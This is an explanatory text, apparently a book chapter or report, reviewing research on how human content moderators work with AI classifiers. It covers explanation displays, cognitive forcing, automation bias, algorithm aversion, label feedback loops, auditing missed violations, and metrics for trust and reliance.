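Professional moderators rarely take part in published experiments, but *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) recruited 25 from Snapchat, none of them new hires. Each judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three displays. The first display showed only the post. The second added the policy rule that the post had supposedly broken. The paper calls this explanation "generic" because the same text would appear beside any post that broke that rule. The third tagged words in the post. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, it would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

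Moderators saw the displays in different orders, and the researchers rotated three sets of posts among the displays so that a difficult set couldn't make one display look slow. Moderators took 18.14 seconds a post on average. Adding the policy rule made no measurable difference. The tags saved 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4%, which would save about 4.6 of the 62 hours of work in the earlier example of a 12,370-post queue.

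The time saved varied between moderators. Nine of the 25 were significantly faster with the tags, 13 showed no significant change and three were slower. All three had started with the tags, when they may still have been getting used to posts unlike those they normally review. In a survey afterwards, 21 moderators preferred the tags and 15 said they had used them consistently. Only two had consistently taken the policy rule into account, perhaps because moderators already knew the policy by heart.

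Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. The explanations came from human annotators, because the best model available for producing tags scored only about 53% on the standard measure. The researchers then planted errors to imitate a fallible model. In each display, 90% of posts broke the rules and 10% did not. Where the display had explanations, 80% of posts broke the rules and had a correct explanation, 10% broke the rules but had a wrong one, and 10% broke no rule but had an explanation of why they did. Accuracy did not drop even on the posts with planted errors, and some moderators noticed the errors and complained.

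This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Wrong explanations of hateful posts still pointed to a violation, so a moderator who believed one would have reached the right verdict anyway. The explanations could mislead moderators into a wrong verdict only on the 80 permitted posts in each display. Because 90% of the posts were violations, answering "violation" every time would have scored 90%, close to the 92% scored by the best moderator working without explanations. The answers treated as correct also came from crowdworkers, who may be less reliable than the moderators.

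Pointing moderators to the right place should save more time when there is more to search. A reviewer may not have time to watch all of a long video, and has to keep hundreds of detailed rules in mind. In *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022) built two displays for reviewers at Google who regularly work on live queues. One drew the classifier's scores as a line graph along the video's timeline, so reviewers could jump to the peaks. The other marked suspected violations as segments on the timeline, each labelled with a rule, and let reviewers accept or reject them.

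With the graph, reviewers spent 14% less time on rule-breaking videos longer than ten minutes and 20% less on those longer than half an hour. On a sample of ordinary traffic, their precision, judged against the decisions of more experienced reviewers, rose by about 10% and their recall by 1%. Adding the marked segments raised precision by another 10% and recall by 6%. These precision and recall figures are relative changes, and the paper doesn't give the underlying levels. Reviews took 3% longer than with the graph alone, but reviewers marked 24% more violations per video. Part of the improvement may have come from covering more rules, since the segments covered 18 and the graph had room for only seven.

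Deodhar and colleagues saw little evidence of overreliance. They had set the classifier to catch as many violations as possible while keeping about 40% of its suggestions correct, and reviewers accepted 35%. Of the violations that reviewers marked, 56% didn't overlap with any suggestion. So reviewers were rejecting some suggestions and looking elsewhere in the video. But accepting about as many suggestions as were correct doesn't prove that they accepted the correct ones. They might also have found more violations outside the suggested segments if the suggestions hadn't drawn their attention.

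### One recommendation, or arguments for several

Software can give arguments for and against several answers instead of defending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with 450 people in Germany, who were ordinary internet users and not moderators. They reported illegal posts, which involves giving reasons. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users make such reports.

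Each participant saw a feed of 12 posts. Two were illegal under German criminal law, for example because they contained hate speech or offered drugs for sale. Participants had to choose the legal provision that each illegal post broke and explain why. A third of them had no AI help, a third saw one recommended provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. Both displays favoured the same wrong provision, and the display with several provisions gave it the stronger arguments.

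When the AI was wrong, 46% of people who saw a single recommendation chose the right provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments for several. When it was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Which display gives more correct reports overall therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the table below, the first and last rows are measured results, and the middle two are weighted averages of them.

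| Share of posts on which the AI is wrong | One recommendation with a rationale | Arguments for and against several |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | 82% |
| 10% | 83% | 81% |
| 40% | 70% | 79% |
| 100% | 46% | 74% |

The two displays perform equally well when the AI is wrong about 14% of the time. An AI that scans everything may well be wrong less often than that, but in the earlier example of a good routing rule, it was wrong on 40% of the posts in the queue.

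The arguments helped most when the wrong provision was close to the right one, such as incitement instead of hate speech. They helped less when it was plainly irrelevant, because people were more likely to notice the mistake with either display. The real benefit might be smaller than the experiment suggests. Many of the alternative provisions had only minimal or placeholder arguments, which may have made those provisions easier to rule out.

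When the AI was right, the median decision was faster with the single recommendation (about 204 seconds) than with the arguments (236 seconds), though the statistical evidence for a difference was borderline. According to the abstract, a recommendation with a rationale may make people's written reasons worse, but in the results the quality of those reasons did not reliably differ between any of the three groups. The arguments also didn't make people more restrained. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 92% of people who saw the arguments chose a severe penalty such as removal, compared with 81% of those who saw a recommendation, though this difference could also be chance.

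The two experiments seem to support different conclusions about whether it is safe to show people an AI's reasoning, probably because their tasks and errors differed. Wrong explanations did no measurable harm to Snapchat's moderators, while a wrong recommendation left more than half of the users in Germany with the wrong answer. The moderators were answering a yes-or-no question about rules they apply every day, and the tags probably helped them find the important words sooner. The users had to choose between criminal provisions that most of them had presumably never read, so they had little knowledge of their own to check the recommendation against. Every wrong recommendation in Germany also pointed to a wrong answer, whereas half of the planted errors at Snapchat still pointed to the right one.

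The results on speed are also compatible. Calabrese and colleagues compared tags with no help, while Sekwenz and colleagues compared two kinds of help, so tags can save time even though a set of arguments takes longer to read than a single recommendation. The arguments would slow a busy moderator considerably, because the extra 32 seconds is more than Snapchat's moderators spent on an entire post. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest showing the arguments only in uncertain or high-risk cases, for example when the model has low confidence or the user disagrees with it. A platform could do that and tag the words in everything else, but it would need to test the arguments on its own moderators first, since they may be less easily misled than the users were.

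Language models have made written rationales very easy to produce. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) says these rationales are meant to help moderators judge faster, more accurately and more consistently, especially in hard cases that depend on culture or intent. It is largely unknown whether they do, because no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested language-model rationales on working moderators. Calabrese and colleagues mention earlier research in which wrong explanations written by GPT-3 risked persuading crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful. Newer models make fewer mistakes but write more convincingly, so each remaining mistake could be harder to spot.

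### Judging the post before seeing the advice

Platforms can also change when the advice appears. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they decide, such as a checklist for doctors. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three. Some participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

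The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. The table shows how well people found the right ingredient, with the three forcing steps combined.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion after a forcing step |
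|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, apparently because people also rejected more good advice. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, about 67% of answers were correct after a forcing step, compared with about 72% when the suggestion appeared immediately. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex to use.

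The three forcing steps did not differ reliably, so the experiment gives no reason to think that answering first works better than waiting. But answering first suits moderation better because moderators have to read each post and form a view anyway, whereas a 30-second wait would more than double the time Snapchat's moderators spent on a post. If the software showed its advice after the moderator answered, and only when it disagreed, most posts would take no extra time. The platform would also have a record of what the moderator thought before seeing the advice.

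A sensible order might be to show the context and tags with the post, and hold back any recommendation until the moderator has given a verdict. Tags save time only if moderators can see them while reading, and context is of little use after the verdict. Seeing the recommendation afterward helps only if the moderator can tell whether it is better than their own answer. Zhang and colleagues' participants also answered before seeing the AI's help, and knowing its confidence still didn't make them more accurate.

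Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) combined a delay with opposing arguments in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*. They asked 893 people to write a note adding context to a political post, as volunteers do for Community Notes on X. Participants then revised their notes after receiving GPT-4 feedback that supported the note, restated it neutrally or argued against it. Another 1,354 people rated the helpfulness of the notes before and after the revisions.

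People were less likely to engage with feedback that argued against them, but those who did were the most likely to improve their notes. That may be partly because people willing to consider an objection are better at revising anyway. Writing a note is also slower and more open-ended than deciding whether to remove a post. Still, the low engagement is a concern for moderation, because a moderator with a long queue has even more reason to skip an argument against a verdict they have already given.

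### Softening what moderators have to read

Software can also change the post to protect the person reading it. In earlier experiments with disturbing images, turning the images grey or blurring them improved reviewers' mood without reducing their accuracy. Text is harder to soften because the distress comes from what it means. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods on Korean news comments. One hid which group a comment attacked. The other used GPT-4o to replace offensive expressions with milder ones. In a comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall", for example, that word became "embarrassing moment".

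The researchers divided 80 people, 11 of whom had moderated an online community, into four groups of 20. Everyone judged the same 100 comments, half of them hateful. A control group saw the original text with the targets and offensive words highlighted. A second group saw the comments with the targets covered, and a third saw them in milder wording. The last group saw both changes but could click to reveal the original.

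All three modified versions made the hateful comments seem less severe. The control group rated them 3.94 out of 5 on average, and the other groups rated them between 3.56 and 3.66. But the modifications didn't make participants feel better. On a scale from −24 to 24, average mood fell from between 10 and 12 before the task to between −0.3 and 2.7 afterwards, with no significant difference between the groups. Fatigue also rose in every group.

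Participants were more positive when asked directly. Three quarters of those who saw the milder wording said it had protected their mental well-being, and some people who could reveal the original said they valued the time to prepare for it. The session lasted only about an hour, and many participants came from a university's online communities, so the results are weak evidence about someone who reads hate speech for months. A benefit too small to notice in an hour could still matter over that time.

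Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in all four groups. Recall was 62% in the control group and ranged from 54% in the group with covered targets to 71% in the group that could reveal the original. The abstract reports a slight increase in recall, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in time was much clearer, with the control group taking 18 minutes and the groups with milder wording taking 25 to 26. That adds at least four seconds a comment, about three times what the tags saved at Snapchat.

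Covering the target can also remove information a moderator needs, since an insult may break a hate speech rule only if it attacks a protected group. Milder wording can likewise hide what a moderator needs to judge a reclaimed slur, or a poem that repeats slurs to condemn them. A button that reveals the original largely avoids this problem, and 85% of the participants who had one said that seeing the original expressions helped them do the task.

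## What new errors does the pairing create?

Some mistakes happen only because a moderator and a classifier work together. A moderator who sees "hate speech: 0.97" beside a post may remove it, even though the thread shows the author is quoting someone else. Another may skim past a threat because the software highlighted nothing in it. Both are examples of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence that a person has or could get. Psychologists call the first an error of commission (acting on wrong advice) and the second an error of omission (missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm).

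### Relying on the machine too much

The classic evidence comes from aviation research. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and some gauges for 100 events that required them to press a button. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid missed six events and gave wrong advice on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

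| Average number of correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid got right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 events with wrong advice | about 6 | 2.1 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The "about 6" is the total minus the two rows above it. The aid produced about 11 extra correct responses and about six new errors, so people did better with it overall. At the same rates, it would have stopped helping if it had been wrong on about one event in five or more.

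The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. A moderator with that attitude might never open the thread, or might open it and discount what they read.

Reviewers can also let more errors through when disagreeing takes extra work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, imitating mistakes that language models make. When participants had to type in the right number after rejecting a figure, they rejected fewer figures, including fewer wrong ones. A review tool could have the same effect if it lets moderators uphold a flag with one click but asks for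 a written reason to dismiss it.

Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of mistakes they couldn't spot without understanding the rules for reporting emissions. That's discouraging for moderation, where many classifier errors concern what a post means or how a rule applies.

A team can look for errors of commission by hiding the flag on some posts. If moderators remove quoted slurs more often when they can see the flag, they are probably deferring to the classifier. Errors of omission are harder to spot. At Google, more than half of the violations that video reviewers marked lay outside the segments the software had suggested. A fall in that share would be a warning that reviewers were missing violations outside those segments, although it could also mean that the software had improved.

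### Do language models and experts change this?

Language models can generate arguments for their advice, which might make bad advice more dangerous. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an assistant. The researchers instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

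In a study by Jones and colleagues, when participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, so people couldn't tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one. Moderators often get no such feedback on their removals. But the study used questions that people found hard, and conversations were much more persuasive than a bare hint, so a label beside a post would probably have less influence.

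Experts seem to resist an AI's suggestions better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their verdict to match the AI only 67 times. Of those changes, 29 were right and 38 were wrong, so the pathologists abandoned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments. Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, but it made them larger.

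In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 young people from the general public in nine countries. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice and could change their answers. Cadets followed wrong advice from an "AI algorithm" about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't show that it does.

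Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would be serious underreliance. But the figure is hard to interpret, since their count of trials is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. It probably includes people who kept their answer because the advice agreed with it.

Earlier experiments also suggest that experts are less prone to automation bias than other participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online crowdworkers with no stake in the task. This fits the Snapchat experiment, where wrong explanations did not measurably harm professional moderators' performance. But the *International AI Safety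 Report 2026* notes that automation bias also seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable. Experience may protect moderators less when they have a few seconds per post and a target to meet.

### Losing confidence after a mistake

People can also overreact to a machine's errors. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with almost 2,400 people. In one task, participants used application data to predict how well business students would do. They then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their cash bonus. In one experiment, the choice was between the model's forecasts and another person's.

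The model was more accurate than the human in every experiment, but people who had seen its results, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it. Among those who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better, and even they tended to choose it less often than people who hadn't seen it perform. Seeing the human make larger errors did little to reduce confidence in the human.

A moderator who has seen the classifier flag a news report as hate speech might likewise dismiss its next few flags too quickly. The risk may be smaller than in the experiments because a moderator can judge each flag separately, while participants usually had to accept or reject the model for a whole series of forecasts. Rejecting a classifier can also be sensible, as it was for the Reddit moderators who had Lai and colleagues' toxicity model shut down. A team should suspect algorithm aversion if dismissals rise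 after a well-known mistake but experts find the flags as accurate as before.

Mistakes may have this effect only when people know about them. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures wrong for half of their participants, but this group accepted later figures about as often as the others did. Nobody had told them about the errors, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true outcomes. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, trust in bad assistants also fell only when participants received feedback.

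People may also be more forgiving of language models than of older statistical models. When Jones and colleagues compared language models with human advisers, participants followed the models 83% of the time and the humans 65%, and a good track record helped the models more than it helped the humans.

### Rare errors and fading skills

A more accurate classifier gives moderators fewer mistakes to catch, which may make each one easier to miss. At 18 seconds a post, a moderator reads 200 flagged posts an hour. Raising the share of correct flags from 97% to 99.5% cuts the false alarms in that hour from six to one. At the higher rate, a moderator who removed every flagged post without reading it would be right 99.5% of the time.

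In *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses factories and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour without their attention slipping. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same could happen with a form that asks moderators to tick a reason for every removal.

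This evidence transfers only partly to moderation. Someone working through a queue must decide every few seconds, which may hold their attention better than watching a dial that rarely moves. A platform could test this by planting a few posts with known answers and checking whether moderators miss more of them late in a shift, or when violations or false alarms are rare.

Bainbridge's better-known argument is that automation gives operators less practice at ordinary work, although they need more skill than before when something goes wrong. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which tends to be the difficult part. She worried that automated plants were relying on people who had learned the job by hand, and that their successors would not gain the same knowledge. So very reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

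A moderation classifier might decide the obvious cases and leave moderators only disputed jokes and reclaimed slurs. Moderators would still get plenty of practice at hard judgements, unlike an operator who watches a machine all day. But they could lose their sense of what ordinary posts look like, and new moderators would have few clear cases to learn from. Bainbridge offered an argument rather than an experiment, and nobody seems to have measured this loss among moderators. If it occurs, moderators should get worse over several months at judging a fixed mix of posts with the classifier switched off.

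### When moderators' verdicts become training data

A moderator's mistake affects one post, but it can lead to errors on others if the platform trains its next classifier on moderators' verdicts. In the earlier example, moderators correctly removed 2,160 hateful posts and wrongly removed 997 permitted ones. If the platform uses those removals as training examples of hate speech, 32% of the examples will be mislabeled.

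Now suppose the moderators defer more and wrongly remove 30% of the permitted posts in the queue instead of 10%. If they still remove 2,160 hateful posts, 58% of the training examples labeled hateful are wrong. Many of these mistakes will also be similar. If the classifier tends to flag posts that quote slurs to condemn them, and moderators approve those flags, the next classifier learns that such posts are hateful and repeats the mistake.

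Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who corrected a machine's labels made more systematic errors, while people who labelled from scratch made more random ones. A classifier can learn a false rule from systematic errors, whereas random ones partly cancel out. Beck and colleagues didn't train a model on their participants' answers, so their experiment doesn't show how fast such damage would build up.

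The platform's own statistics could make the problem look like progress. If the platform measures precision by how often moderators uphold a flag, its estimate rises from 26% to 42% when they start deferring more, although the classifier's true precision is still 19%. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between moderators can also mislead, because people who saw the same suggestion may make the same mistake. A rising share of upheld flags is a warning sign if experts who can't see the classifier's output find no improvement.

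Unflagged posts can create the opposite problem if developers use them as examples of permitted speech, because any violations among them train the next classifier not to flag similar posts.

### Violations that nobody sees

The classifier in the example missed 600 of the 3,000 hateful posts, leaving them among the 987,630 posts it didn't flag. If moderators see only flagged posts, nobody knows that it missed 600 or that its recall is 80%.

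User reports reveal only some of the violations the classifier missed. If users reported 60 of the 600, a platform that counted only known violations would conclude that its classifier had caught 2,400 out of 2,460, or 98%. That percentage rises when users report fewer of the missed violations.

A random check avoids this bias but finds few violations. Among 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged posts, moderators would expect to find about six (10,000 × 600 / 987,630). Each one represents about 99 in the whole group, so finding six would give an estimate of about 590 missed violations and a recall of 80%. But by chance, moderators could easily find as few as two or as many as 11, which would put the estimated recall at 92% or 69%. The platform therefore could not tell whether a new classifier that caught 85% of violations was an improvement. To reduce the typical error in the number of missed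 violations to about 10%, moderators would need to find about 100 of them, which means reading about 165,000 posts.

Sampling by score can help, because missed violations are more common just below the threshold. The platform divides the unflagged posts into groups by score, checks some from each group and estimates the total as:

missed violations = sum over all groups of (posts in the group / posts checked) × violations found

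Suppose it checks 5,000 of the 40,000 highest-scoring unflagged posts and 5,000 of the rest. Each violation found in the high-scoring group counts as eight, and each one found in the rest counts as about 190. How much this improves the estimate depends on how the 600 missed violations are split between the two groups.

| Missed violations in the high-scoring group | Found by a random check | Found when sampling by score | Typical error, random check | Typical error, sampling by score |
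|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 of 600 | 6 | 68 | ±240 | ±125 |
| 400 of 600 | 6 | 51 | ±240 | ±200 |

Sampling by score always finds far more violations here, which is useful for retraining the classifier. But it improves the estimate much less when many violations have low scores, because each violation that happens to be sampled from the low-scoring posts adds 190 to the estimated total. The real classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested gave many hateful tweets low scores, so the second row may be closer to practice, or even optimistic. The platform can't skip the low-scoring group, because it probably contains threats in slang that the classifier has never learned.

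### What the remedies cost

At 18 seconds a post, a random audit of 10,000 posts takes 50 hours, compared with 62 hours for the entire queue of flagged posts. The auditor also has to spot rare violations, about one in every eight hours of reading. An auditor who misses half of them will estimate the classifier's recall at about 89% instead of the true 80%. Planting known violations in the audit would show how many the auditor misses.

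Tonneau and colleagues showed on Twitter that random sampling works for measuring hate speech, but they didn't test whether regular audits reduce a platform's mistakes. An AI could read the sampled posts much more cheaply than people could, but if it also fails to recognize the slang, the audit will miss the same posts as the classifier.

A second review of every flagged post would take another 62 hours. Having a second person check only the 3,157 posts that the first moderator wants to remove would take about 16 hours. If the second person is also right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the first, wrongful removals fall from 997 to about 100, but the second person also wrongly rejects 216 correct removals.

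It's hard to expect two people to judge independently if both see the same flag and the same cropped image. In a second experiment, Skitka compared students working alone with students working in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds. The second student also had to do arithmetic and sat at the same display, so the experiment doesn't closely match two moderators working separately. A platform could make reviews more independent by hiding the flag and the first verdict from the second person.

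Rotation could mean moving people between queues before their attention slips, though they would lose some specialist knowledge. Bainbridge suggested another version, in which operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Moderators could spend half an hour a day judging posts without highlights or recommendations. This would add little work, because the posts need a verdict anyway. Going by the Snapchat experiment, working without tagged words would add about two minutes. To keep up their skill at easy cases, moderators would also have to review some posts that the classifier normally handles alone, which is extra work. Both versions come from research on industry and aviation, and no published study seems to have tested either with moderators.

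Better evidence supports training people on known errors, though it again comes from simulated flying. In Skitka's second experiment, students with ordinary instructions followed wrong advice on an average of 3.8 of six occasions. Students who had learned about errors of omission and commission, and how to avoid them, followed it on 2.6. Telling students they must verify the advice had no reliable effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. None of these measures reduced errors of omission.

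A moderation team could also mix past classifier mistakes into the queue and show moderators the right answer immediately after each one. This would provide the feedback that people needed in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Adding 5% to the queue this way would take about three hours a day, plus the time experts need to agree on the answers. The Snapchat experiment didn't test whether seeing planted errors improved moderators' later work. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a machine's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it. Including cases that the classifier got right, and telling moderators which cases were planted, might reduce that risk.

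## How can a moderator's trust in a classifier be measured?

In an augmented intelligence setting, moderators choose whether to accept or override each of the classifier's recommendations, and the team can compare these recorded choices with ground truth. If the team has trained its moderators to question the classifier, it can check whether they now question it more, and whether they do so on the right posts. Under full automation, moderators make no such choices, so researchers can only collect opinions about the classifier.

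For *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) gave 320 people written descriptions of how a prison sentence or a meal plan would be decided. In some descriptions an AI model decided alone, and in others a person decided with its help. Participants then rated statements such as "This decision-making process is trustworthy". This method works even for systems that nobody has built. But the participants saw no model output, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would have followed the model when it was wrong.

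People's opinions of a system can be imprecise even when they see its output. In *How Fake News Affect Trust*, Heuer and Breiter (2020) asked 82 students at a German vocational school to rate groups of five news stories that they believed a machine learning system had picked for them. The students gave lower ratings to groups made up entirely of untrustworthy stories, but they rated four moderately trustworthy stories and one untrustworthy one about the same as five moderately trustworthy ones. A moderator who rates a classifier at the end of a shift might likewise give it a good score despite one serious mistake.

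Some arrangements fall between these two. In half of the conditions in Zhang and colleagues' income-guessing experiment, people had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI before seeing its prediction. The researchers call this a stricter test of trust, and it also means that the prediction can't influence that decision. Moderators who write keyword rules for conditional delegation make a similar choice about a whole group of posts. The classifier then acts alone on those posts, and moderators show a later change of mind only by editing or deleting the rule.

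### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could lose out. Reliance is a behaviour, and trustworthiness is how well the classifier does the job.

In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and the effort involved also affect what people do. So trust guides reliance without fully determining it, and each of the three can change while the other two stay the same:

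- Trustworthiness falls when a new insult spreads and the classifier can't recognise it. If moderators don't notice, they trust it and rely on it as before. Lee and See describe a cruise ship, the *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.
- Reliance rises when the queue doubles overnight. Moderators think no better of the classifier, but they accept more of its flags because they have nine seconds for each post instead of 18.
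- Trust falls when moderators hear that the classifier has made embarrassing mistakes elsewhere. They may go on accepting its flags if the review tool demands a written reason for every dismissal.

If the share of flags that moderators accept rises from 80% to 90%, the platform can't tell from that number whether moderators trust the classifier more, the classifier has improved, or the queue has grown.

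Lee and See also name three ways trust can fit a machine's abilities well or badly. Calibration, which earlier described a classifier's scores, here means how closely a person's trust matches the machine's ability. Resolution is how precisely their trust reflects differences in that ability. Specificity is how far their trust attaches to particular parts or functions of the machine instead of the whole. Suppose half of a classifier's flags are for spam and half are for slurs, and it is right about 95% of the spam flags but only 55% of the slur flags. A moderator who gives every flag a 75% chance of being right is correct on average, but their trust isn't specific enough, so they will be too suspicious of the spam flags and too accepting of the slur flags.

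### Asking moderators what they think

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues introduced a widely used trust questionnaire in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), a report for the US Air Force that became a journal article in 2000. The questionnaire has 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". According to *Towards an empirically determined scale of trust in computerized systems*, a conference paper from the same university, earlier questionnaires had no such empirical basis and didn't separate trust from distrust.

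The newer scale also has problems. Expert reviewers for HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words but used full statements in the finished questionnaire, without reporting how they got from one to the other. Jian and colleagues also reported no test of whether the scale measures what it should. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the scale skews answers towards positive ratings. Some of the wording also fits machines badly. A moderator might reject "The system is deceptive" because they don't think software can intend to deceive anyone.

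A better questionnaire would still measure an attitude, and attitudes predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about relying on an AI system also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, which means the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and concludes that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on an AI when they should.

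Asking moderators about their trust is still useful, because a moderator may accept a flag despite serious doubts, and the record of accepted flags won't show those doubts. A team would probably learn most by asking for a number, such as how many of the next 100 flags the moderator expects to be right. It can then compare the answer with the classifier's precision, as Skitka's flight-simulator experiment compared students' guesses with the aid's record. It can also ask separately about spam, threats and slurs, to see whether the moderator's trust varies with the classifier's precision on each.

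### Counting what moderators do

Behavioural measures of trust use the moderator's and the classifier's verdicts. Suppose a moderator judges whether each of 1,000 posts is a violation, then sees the classifier's verdict and gives a final answer. On 820 posts, both are initially right, and on 30, both are wrong. The moderator keeps their answer on all 850. On another 100 posts, the moderator is initially wrong and the classifier is right, and the moderator switches on 70. On the last 50, the moderator is initially right and the classifier is wrong. The moderator keeps their answer on 30 of these and switches on 20.

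The agreement rate is the share of final verdicts that match the classifier's. Here it is 940 out of 1,000 (850 + 70 + 20), or 94%. On 850 of those 940 posts, the moderator had reached the same verdict alone, so the high rate doesn't show near-total deference. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, because the other cases don't clearly show whether the person relied on the AI.

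The switch rate is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. The moderator switched on 90 of the 150 disagreements, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis define the rate as a share of all decisions, which would make it 9%, so a published switch rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

When people answer with a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. The usual formula is:

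weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a moderator first puts the chance of a violation at 40%, sees the classifier's estimate of 90% and settles on 60%, they have moved 20 of the 50 points toward the classifier, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The measure suits severity ratings better than yes-or-no verdicts, and it becomes erratic when the first answer is close to the advice.

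None of these numbers depends on whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed a pair of measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers right advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers wrong advice:

RAIR = switches to right advice / posts where the person was first wrong and the advice was right

RSR = refusals of wrong advice / posts where the person was first right and the advice was wrong

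The moderator in the example has a RAIR of 70/100, or 0.70, and an RSR of 30/50, or 0.60. The table compares this moderator with two others who make the same first judgments and see the same advice.

| | RAIR | RSR | Switch rate | Agreement rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator in the example | 0.70 | 0.60 | 60% | 94% | 92% |
| Gives in to all wrong advice | 0.40 | 0.00 | 60% | 94% | 86% |
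| Resists all wrong advice | 0.90 | 1.00 | 60% | 94% | 96% |

All three moderators switch on 90 posts, so their switch and agreement rates are identical. Their first judgments were 87% accurate, and the classifier alone is 92% accurate. The second moderator's final accuracy is below 87%, so that moderator would have done better without the classifier. The third moderator's final decisions are more accurate than both the first judgments and the classifier alone.

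The two measures also show what complementarity requires, meaning final verdicts more accurate than either the moderator or the classifier alone. The final verdicts are more accurate than the moderator's first judgments if switches to right advice outnumber switches to wrong advice, which they do here by 70 to 20. They are more accurate than the classifier if the moderator holds firm in more cases when right than when wrong. The moderator in the example does each 30 times, so the final verdicts are only as accurate as the classifier's, though one more switch to right advice or one more rejection of wrong advice would make them more accurate.

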